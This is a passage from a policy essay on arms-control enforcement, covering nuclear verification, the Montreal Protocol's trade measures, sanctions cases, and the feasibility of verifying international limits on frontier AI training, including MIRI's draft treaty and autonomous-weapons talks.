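Philippe and Mian see the treaty's lack of a fixed procedure as an advantage, because the details would differ from country to country. They point to Ukraine, which blew up missile silos in front of journalists, and to France, which invited foreign experts to see it dismantle plants that had made bomb material. South Africa took its weapons apart in secret and revealed them only in 1993, but its careful records helped inspectors check that it had declared all its material.

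Iraq's experience supports the argument for keeping records. It secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 without properly documenting their destruction, and twelve years later it could not prove they were gone.

The proposal is weaker for large arsenals, where the stakes are highest. South Africa had only six bombs, and the warheads in Ukraine went to Russia, but a country with a large arsenal may not know exactly how much material it has made. In 2012 the United States published a history of its plutonium that left 2.4 tonnes unexplained, enough for about 300 bombs at eight kilograms each. Nobody suspects that the United States hid this plutonium, but even full disclosure would not let a rival rule out a few dozen hidden warheads.

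Citizen reporting also depends on people being able to accuse their government safely. In Russia, China or North Korea, outsiders could not tell whether a lack of reports meant there were no violations. A government that is sincere about disarmament may also be succeeded by one that is not. Philippe and Mian's measures are worthwhile because they would make a reversal slower and more visible, but possessors would probably still demand inspectors who can count warheads and search undeclared sites.

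### Can a norm replace inspections?

A norm can hold without inspectors when violations are impossible to hide and states give up little by complying. The moratorium on large nuclear tests meets both conditions. A norm against using nuclear weapons meets the first, since everyone would know of a nuclear attack. Investigators might still have to establish who was responsible, as they did after chemical attacks in Syria.

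The Soviet biological programme shows that a powerful member can secretly produce a banned weapon for years, even when the ban is popular, if there are no inspections. The usual lesson is that such bans need inspectors, since a state can easily deny an accusation made without proof. But inspections deter violations only if other governments care enough about the rule to act on the evidence. In North Korea and Syria, inspectors found the truth but changed little.

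Verification matters more to the nuclear ban as disarmament advances. The ban's current members have no warheads, and most show no wish for any, so better inspections would change little today. States with nuclear weapons could also cut their arsenals by thousands of warheads with only moderate checks. Verification becomes a severe problem when arsenals are close to zero, because a few hidden warheads could then decide a war. Nobody has yet designed inspections that could reliably find them, and a government that expects its rivals to hide some has a reason to keep its own last warheads, even if it dislikes the weapons.

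## Can members make it costly to stay outside?

Treaty members can also refuse to trade with outsiders until joining becomes the better choice. This approach relies on neither stigma nor inspections. Its best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, aerosol cans and electronics. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, and installed equipment worth over $128 billion relied on them. Industry insisted that it had no affordable substitutes.

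The largest producing countries negotiated the protocol and joined early, so the ban included the main possessors from the start. To take effect, the protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. American industry alone used about a third of the world's CFCs, so the protocol could hardly have started without the United States. The trade limits were aimed at the other countries, including those that might build new factories to supply the markets members were giving up. Economists call this shift of production to outsiders "leakage".

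Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, according to UNEP's current text of *Article 4*. The article also covers imports of products that contain CFCs, and commits members to discouraging exports of the technology for making CFCs. Negotiators had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Experts found this impracticable, and members never adopted it, as Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*.

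The original Montreal Protocol, published by UNEP, banned only developing-country members from exporting controlled substances to non-parties. From 1993, richer members' exports to non-parties counted towards their own consumption limits. The OECD explains that this gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. A non-party could also keep its trade by obeying the limits and reporting its data, so its conduct mattered more than whether it had joined.

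Poorer countries received extra time and money. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could meet each deadline ten years late. In 1990 members also agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover developing countries' compliance costs. By July 2007 it had received $2.27 billion, according to Barrett. China and India, which had refused to join without such help, joined in 1991 and 1992 respectively.

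Membership reached 163 by 1997, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

### How much did the trade ban contribute?

Barrett, an economist who has written about the protocol for decades, gives the trade ban much of the credit. He says members never had to impose it, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out, which was to stop production from moving abroad.

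Ratification dates offer one way to check this. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled governments that decide in each period whether to join, and estimated whether one country's ratification sped up or delayed the others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, report his finding that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol led other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction. His model allows the benefits of membership to rise over time, which makes the result more convincing than a count of who joined when. But the fund, better science and cheaper substitutes all arrived within a few years, so a single list of dates can't fully separate their effects.

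Conditions for the protocol were also unusually good. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists an easily understood danger (skin cancer), agreement among scientists, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Barrett adds that the companies making CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. DuPont, the main American producer, said in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Most outsiders were therefore giving up something they could soon replace, so fairly modest pressure could change their minds.

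### Chemical trade and the American ratification

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the limits on trade with non-parties depend on which of three lists, called schedules, a chemical is on:

| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents and mustard gas, with almost no civilian use | Banned from the start |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes and to make mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
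| 3 | Phosgene, used in large quantities to make plastics | Allowed if the buyer certifies peaceful use |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members led the American chemical industry to support the treaty. The Senate had left the convention unratified since 1993. In October 1996 Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, so the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

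The trade argument probably helped, but $600 million was only about 1% of the industry's exports, and the senators had other reasons to act. A country that missed the deadline would have no seat on the convention's governing council at first, and none of its citizens could serve as inspectors. The trade limits did not persuade the United States to disarm, because it had already decided to give up the weapons. A 1985 law required the army to destroy most of its old stock, and in 1991 President George H.W. Bush promised to destroy all of it once the convention took effect.

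Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than 25 years, even though members may not sell them schedule 2 chemicals. These chemicals make up a small part of world trade, and the most valuable of the controlled chemicals are on schedule 3, which members can still sell to outsiders. A government that sees any military value in keeping the option of chemical weapons can afford to lose the schedule 2 trade.

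### Barrett's tipping point

In Barrett's explanation of the Montreal Protocol, joining becomes more attractive as more countries join. A country outside the treaty loses trade with every member, so its losses grow with the membership, while what it must give up to join stays the same. Eventually the losses from staying out exceed the losses from joining, and each remaining outsider does better by joining.

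In the simplest case, a country joins when

*k × g > c*

Here *k* is the number of other countries that have already joined the ban, *g* is what an outsider loses for each member that stops trading with it, and *c* is what it would lose by giving up the technology.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are eleven identical countries. A country outside the ban loses 3 units for each member, and a country that gives up the technology loses 13.

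- If four countries form a coalition, an outsider loses 12 units of trade by staying out but saves 13, so it stays out. Each member has only three partners and would lose just 9 by leaving, so the coalition falls apart.
- If six countries form it, an outsider loses 18 by staying out and joins. Each member has five partners and would lose 15 by leaving, so it stays. Every new member raises the loss for those still outside, until all eleven have joined.

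The same treaty can therefore fail completely or attract everyone, depending on how many countries start it. A minimum participation rule prevents it from starting with too few. If the treaty binds nobody until six countries have ratified it, no government risks being bound with only three others, and none loses anything by signing early.

The threshold rises if the technology is worth more. It also rises if outsiders retaliate by refusing to trade with members, because a country that joins then loses its trade with everyone still outside. With *N* countries in all, it joins only when

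*k × g > c + (N − 1 − k) × g*

In the example, these are the numbers of other countries that must already be inside before joining pays:

| Cost of giving up the technology | Without retaliation | With retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5 | 8 |
| 25 | 9 | 10, meaning all the others |
| 40 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

In the last row, even a boycott by all ten other countries costs the outsider only 30 units, so the threat of losing trade cannot make it join. This is why an industry's size matters. Aaron Scher proposes a treaty against superintelligence that would rely partly on export controls and sanctions against outsiders. Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with the $4 trillion stock market value of the chip designer Nvidia. A market's size and a company's share value are not directly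 comparable, but a government would clearly demand far more to give up the larger industry.

A total trade ban raises the threshold just as retaliation does, even if outsiders do nothing, because members lose the trade too. Lecture slides on Barrett's model from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) include this loss for both members and outsiders. They also show that members gain from the trade ban because it stops production from shifting to countries outside.

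Real countries differ, so the threshold depends on which countries join as well as how many. Losing access to the European Union's market could hurt an exporter more than losing access to fifty small ones. Barrett describes how the EU used the importance of its market against the United States, which had imposed steel tariffs in 2002. After the World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs, the EU prepared its own on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, the state that had decided the 2000 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to begin in December 2003. Trade pressure can therefore make even the strongest outsider give way, although this dispute was only about steel.

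Retaliation is hard to rule out. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on countries outside it. He assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that nobody could rely on such a promise, because countries refrain from tariffs mainly when they expect retaliation.

### Students play the game

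Barrett and Dannenberg tested the tipping model with students at two German universities. They put the students in groups of five and paid them according to their results. Each group could keep trade separate from a costly contribution to a common good, or link the two so that members stopped trading with anyone who did not contribute. Those excluded from trade retaliated automatically.

The researchers compared two ways of deciding whether to impose the link. Under one rule, a single player could impose it on the whole group. Under the other, it took effect only if enough players to pass the tipping point voted for it, and those players then had to contribute. The researchers also varied the value of trade. When it was high, a player gained by contributing once three of the other four players did, and when it was low, only once all four did.

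| Value of trade | One player could impose the link | A large enough majority had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 of 20 groups tried it, and 15 succeeded | 19 of 20 tried it, and almost all succeeded |
| Low | All 20 tried it, and fewer than half succeeded | Three-quarters tried it and succeeded |

Groups were more willing to try the link when one player could impose it, but they did better overall when they had to agree first. The majority rule succeeded partly by design, since supporters could not back out for five rounds. Still, some groups never adopted a link that would have left everyone better off. The players faced equal payoffs and had no reason to fear one another, so the results are more informative about how to start a coalition than about how to influence a hostile state.

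Later negotiators copied the idea in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to the Montreal Protocol. Its ban on trade with non-parties starts in 2033, provided at least 70 parties have ratified. *How to enforce climate agreements with trade measures*, an Oman Observer article that Barrett co-wrote, credits this design with making ratification worthwhile for every country. By January 2026, years before the ban could affect anyone, 172 parties had ratified the amendment, including the United States.

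### India and Pakistan wait out the sanctions

When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a 1994 American law required sanctions against both. President Clinton ended most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit, Japan froze new loans, and the G8 group of large economies delayed World Bank lending for anything beyond basic needs.

The sanctions weakened almost at once. In July Congress exempted credit for farm exports, just before Pakistan was due to buy a large amount of wheat, because American farmers would have lost the sale. In the autumn it let the president waive most of the other measures. Pakistan was close to defaulting on its debts, and the United States supported new international loans because bankruptcy seemed likely to make a nuclear-armed state more dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan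 and lifted the remaining sanctions over the tests within two weeks.

A narrower embargo lasted longer. From 1992 the main exporters of nuclear technology, who coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, refused to sell reactors or fuel to most countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear material. This did hurt India, whose reactors were running well below capacity by 2008 because of a uranium shortage.

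But the United States wanted India as a partner as China grew stronger, and in September 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India. In return, India separated its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, opened the civilian plants to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test. The embargo therefore got India to accept some inspections, but not to give up its weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have stopped the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which all now belong to the nuclear ban treaty, resisted until the last days and then gave way under American pressure.

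### North Korea under near-total sanctions

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test. In 2016 and 2017 it banned the country's main exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and limited its oil imports. China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, enforced much of the sanctions regime for a while. South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korean exports fell by about 86% in 2018.

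This pressure may have had some effect. Kim Jong Un stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles in 2018, though he had also announced that his weapons were complete, so he may have needed fewer tests anyway. At talks with Donald Trump in February 2019, he offered to close his main nuclear complex in exchange for relief from the most damaging sanctions, but he never offered to give up the warheads he already had. Trump wanted more, and the talks failed.

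The coalition then weakened. Scher points out that the sanctions legally bind every UN member, but he shows a map of countries that have broken them. Russia began buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported violations.

North Korea is close to the last row of the table. Its trade was small before the sanctions, so outsiders had little to take away, and its leaders believe the bomb protects them from being overthrown. Timing also weakened the sanctions. Washington's threats against South Korea and Taiwan succeeded before either country had a bomb. By 2016 North Korea had already spent the money and endured years of isolation to get its weapons, and giving them up would not have reversed either.

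### What members would need to control

Trade pressure, like a refusal to host or supply an arsenal, works only if members control something that outsiders need. Uranium is one example for the nuclear ban's members, because Kazakhstan and Namibia together mine about half the world's supply. But the nuclear-armed states already have enough material for their weapons, so a cut-off would mainly affect their power stations. It would also hurt Kazakhstan, which earns a lot from uranium, sells much of it to Russia and China, and runs some of its mines jointly with companies from both. Canada and Australia, which have not joined the ban, could eventually replace some of the lost supply.

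Outsiders must also be unable to quickly replace what they lose. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada stopped helping it build reactors, and India learned to build its own from the Canadian design. The cut-off slowed India's programme for years but left it less dependent on foreign suppliers. A coalition that takes too long to form, or that announces its threats years in advance, also gives outsiders time to develop replacements.

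Finally, members must keep to the boycott even when breaking it would be profitable. Each outsider offers a reward to the first country that resumes trade, such as wheat sales, military bases or artillery shells. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this problem because its trade ban also protected members' companies from cheaper foreign competitors. MARPOL, an international agreement on oil tankers, had a similar advantage. Barrett and Dannenberg note that coastal states wanted to keep polluting tankers out of their ports anyway, and shipowners had to meet the standard to use those ports. Countries that impose sanctions on a nuclear-armed state usually get no such benefit, so the sanctions tend to last only until one of those countries needs something from that state.

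## Can limits on AI be checked as nuclear material is?

Trade limits and inspections depend on something that officials can find and measure, such as a tank of CFCs or a store of plutonium. An AI model is a computer file containing billions of numbers, called weights. Companies train the model by using specialised chips to adjust these numbers until it performs well. Inspectors can't weigh the file or see it from a satellite, so most proposals to limit AI would have them monitor the chips instead.

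On the features that mattered in the earlier cases, AI compares with nuclear weapons like this:

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Plutonium and enriched uranium, missiles, bombers | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
| Scarce inputs | Bomb material and the plants that make it | The most advanced chips, which few factories can make |
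| Civilian value | Mainly electricity and medicine | Uses in almost every industry |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone who has the file can copy it |
| Speed of change | A bomb of 1945 design would still matter | Each year the same ability takes much less computing |
| Certainty of harm | Plain since Hiroshima | Experts disagree about the gravest risks |

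Most of these differences make AI harder to limit. Armies could do without landmines, and the makers of CFCs could sell the replacements, but AI companies have no safer product that would earn them as much. Scientists also agreed about the ozone layer before governments acted.

### The case against the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in defence technology, object to governing AI like nuclear technology in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that nuclear technology has one overriding strategic use, the bomb, and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere and is not itself a weapon.

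Some critics of the nuclear model describe it as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken many to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. These critics add that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They would rather model AI oversight on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that many countries use.

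This is a strong argument against trying to control AI in general. Supporters of limits reply that they want to control only the training of the most capable models. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), such training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the fast memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors.

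Uranium is also less scarce than the comparison suggests. Many countries mine it, and the main obstacle to building a bomb is the large, specialised plant needed to enrich the uranium. A factory for advanced chips is at least as hard to build. China may well build one, as Horowitz and Kahn expect. That would weaken American export controls against China more than a treaty China had joined, because the treaty would let inspectors visit Chinese factories.

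If AI's value grows gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, that may even help a treaty. A small hidden project would produce only slightly better AI and gain its owner little, so inspectors could miss it without much harm. A superintelligence, however, might give its first builder a lasting lead. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge this possibility but call the concept ambiguous and unproven. If a superintelligence could give such a lead, missing a single project could be decisive, as it could be with the last few hidden warheads.

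### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, believes that a superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published the text of a possible treaty to prevent such a system from being built. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain each article and compare it with earlier arms agreements. Their view of the danger is more pessimistic than most. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

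The draft limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model:

- Members must report any training run above 10²² FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) and obtain approval before it starts.
- They may not conduct or permit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of models that already exist, the ceiling is 10²³.
- They must place every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

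These limits are strict enough that the treaty would ban new training on a scale companies had passed before it was written. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

Members would have 120 days to declare their clusters and would then update the register every 90 days. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Afterwards inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

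Much of the work of checking limits on AI would resemble the IAEA's. According to figures cited by Scher and colleagues, the agency covers more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Private ownership need not prevent inspections, since the United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The government might have to compensate companies, however, if it took their chips.

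Unlike the NPT, the draft puts the leading possessors under inspection along with everyone else, but it also gives them control of the system. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, sets policy by consensus and can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's board of governors, but that board has 35 members, none with a veto.

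The council must also approve "challenge inspections", which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. As written, the article on the council would let either government block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's governing council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this potential veto by having each country's intelligence agencies investigate the other country. MIRI's *Summary* lists responses to violations, starting with sanctions and ending, if everything else fails, with targeted cyber or military attacks.

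### What could sixteen chips do?

The rule on clusters is meant to make a banned training run impractically slow on chips that nobody monitors. How slow follows from a simple calculation:

*time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)*

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, and 50% is good but realistic. The draft defines an H100 as performing 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation therefore perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (16 × 990 trillion × 0.5). Developers can also train in a less precise 8-bit format, which roughly doubles the speed, and under the draft those operations count in full.

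| Threshold | Time in 16-bit arithmetic | Time in 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, needs approval | 14.6 days | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP, ban on further training of existing models | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, ban on all training | 4 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues, also assuming 8-bit arithmetic, calculate that the largest permitted cluster would take 7.3 days to reach the monitored range and two years to reach the main ban. They conclude that it could easily reach the first but could hardly reach the second, which is fair for a single cluster. The limit on further training is easier to exceed, because someone could train an existing model past it in less than five months.

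Several clusters working together would be faster. Ten clusters of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days in the 8-bit format if they lost no time exchanging data. The draft treats linked clusters as one, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover it.

### Finding the chips that nobody declared

Undeclared chips pose the same problem as Iraq's undeclared enrichment sites did in the 1980s. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, think inspectors could monitor declared chips and track new ones, but would have great trouble finding small hidden sites.

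The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, however. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, although it is not meant to include smaller sites.

The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on what outsiders could see with the calculation above, for 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

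| Hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | What outsiders could see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 23 days |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | 234 days |

The evidence on detection is thin and rests largely on one program that analyses satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, and sales records or informers may reveal sites that satellites miss. But a government can disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that nobody could then rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

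A cluster of 10,000 AI chips would exceed the draft treaty's main limit on training within three days, while the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. But the limit is set low as a precaution, so exceeding it would not necessarily produce anything dangerous. A training run a hundred times larger than the limit would take the same cluster about eight months, which leaves more time to find it.

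Nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The IAEA can base its figure of eight kilograms of plutonium on the physics of a bomb, but negotiators have no comparable theory for deciding which training runs to ban.

### Better algorithms move the limit

Even a well-chosen limit would go out of date as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The estimates Barnett collects put the yearly reduction anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold, a range wide enough to show that nobody can measure it well.

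Even the slowest rate would undermine the draft quickly. To give the same protection, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years a single chip would exceed the limit. Some advances also arrive suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven on its own.

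This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover work on more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient training and better AI chips, but not applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues expect to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed.

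Limits on AI may be hard to check. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years, and research on algorithms may be even harder to detect because it needs fewer people and no fermenters. A state could also refuse to let inspectors into its classified laboratories, whether or not it was hiding anything there.

AI systems that do research themselves would make interviews with scientists much less useful. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Barnett described companies as racing to automate AI research. If they succeed, inspectors will also need to know what existing models are doing, which is considerably harder than recognising a new training run.

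Training could also move out of large data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents. These models are small by the standards of leading companies, and it is unclear whether the method can match what those companies train. But the paper warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. It also cites Mueller, a more radical sceptic, who says AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would mean controlling computers everywhere.

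### Copies, and a lead of four months

A government that promised to delete a dangerous AI model could not prove it had done so, whereas South Africa could take apart its six bombs and account for the material. Barnett says the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and companies save earlier versions during the process. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so he wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

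Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps a single small cluster. If the developer publishes the weights, as the makers of "open" models do, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and states cannot recall the copies through a later treaty.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The real gap may be longer, because companies don't release everything they have. Still, if a closed model turned out to have a dangerous ability, governments might have only a few months before an open model had it too.

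A four-month lead makes it hard to define a possessor. The NPT could use a fixed date, 1 January 1967, because few other countries were close to a bomb and each of them would need years to build one. The treaty entered into force 20 months after it was opened for signature. If an AI treaty took as long and the lead stayed at four months, countries that counted as non-possessors at the signing could be running better models when the treaty took effect than the possessors had when they signed.

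But a country that can run a model can't necessarily make the next one. Open models such as DeepSeek's come from companies with many chips, and downloading one doesn't give a country those chips or the engineers. If the United States and China stopped large training runs, most of the supply of better open models would stop too. A treaty could therefore workably cover the states that can train frontier models, whereas the states that can use a nearly equal one already include much of the world.

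### Which checks exist today?

Inspectors could start with fairly simple methods, such as visiting declared sites, counting the chips, installing cameras and confirming that machines are switched off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that these methods could be used immediately if governments allowed access, but that the vast majority of the others needed years of research.

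*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on the literature and 18 interviews with experts to describe six ways to check how thousands of chips are being used. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need little new technology, but nobody knows how many violations they would catch. Security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use could give firmer evidence. A determined state could probably defeat all three technical methods until engineers have improved and tested them.

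| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site visits, chip counts, cameras, switching chips off, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence |
| In use for security, but not proof against a hostile state | Chip features that restrict or record which software runs |
| Early tests and models | Recognising training from electricity use |
| Designs | Gateways that record a cluster's data traffic |
| Unsolved | Proof that a state has deleted every copy of a model |

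Work on electricity use has advanced furthest in the past year. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, so a data centre's power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a statistical test that looks for this rhythm in a facility whose operator claims to be running only finished models. The test relies on an assumed model of ordinary use, and the site's electrical equipment may filter out the rhythm before it reaches the meter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the current that feeds the chips. It cites recordings from Nvidia H200s that include training hidden among declared services, which is a more realistic test than a simulation.

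*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would copy all data entering or leaving a cluster and store a timestamped digital fingerprint of it. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprint. This would reveal undeclared work, but inspectors would still have to judge whether the declared work was legal. The gateway is still only a schematic design.

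A cruder method, limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, may be ready sooner. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text but would make large-scale training inefficient. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see anyone's code.

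Progress on chips that could report their own use has been slow. A 2024 estimate was that versions able to resist covert cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, and in August 2026 Barnett wrote that monitoring technology still had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Most of these researchers favour limits on AI, so they have little reason to exaggerate how unready the methods are.

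The checks available now are also the most intrusive. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might learn how to steal a model worth billions of dollars, and American inspectors in China might learn about military systems. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between verification and security in older arms agreements. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so there. The draft would also gather chips into fewer places, partly so that others could disable them in a crisis. After the attacks on Iran's safeguarded facilities, a government may hesitate to give its rivals a list of targets.

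The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections when they signed START I in 1991, despite deep distrust, and hundreds of inspections followed once the treaty was in force. But the inspectors were counting missiles, which nobody could copy and carry away. Devices that could check a data centre without exposing its contents would make a treaty on AI easier to accept. Until someone builds devices that both sides trust, a treaty would have to rely on intrusive inspections or on switching the chips off, which would also give up the benefits of the permitted models.

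## Could countries without frontier AI restrain those that have it?

Inspectors could enter an American or Chinese data centre only with that government's consent. Most other countries train no frontier models, but they would share the harm if one proved dangerous. Some of their diplomats, and researchers who worry about the same danger, have therefore looked for ways to restrain the leading states without their agreement. One is to build a norm, as the campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons tried to do. Another is to form a coalition that makes it expensive for the leading states to go ahead.

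The first approach already has a test case in autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed at the UN in Geneva since 2014.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Once someone switches it on, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). With an ordinary armed drone, by contrast, a remote operator decides whether to fire.

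The Red Cross doubts that autonomous weapons can follow the laws of war, which forbid attacking an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that current machines can't recognize the signs of surrender or serious injury. Human rights groups also worry about who will buy the technology as it gets cheaper. A repressive government could, in theory, send a swarm of drones to kill everyone carrying a poster.

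The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members earlier failed to agree on bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and its members have supported rules on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. They voted 166 to 3 for a resolution in December 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and 164 to 6 for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution in committee.

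The opposition is small, but it now includes the United States, its most important member. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel had joined them by October 2026. American policy on military AI changed more generally after Donald Trump returned to office. In 2025 the United States and Russia opposed a resolution on AI in the military domain, which 166 states supported in committee.

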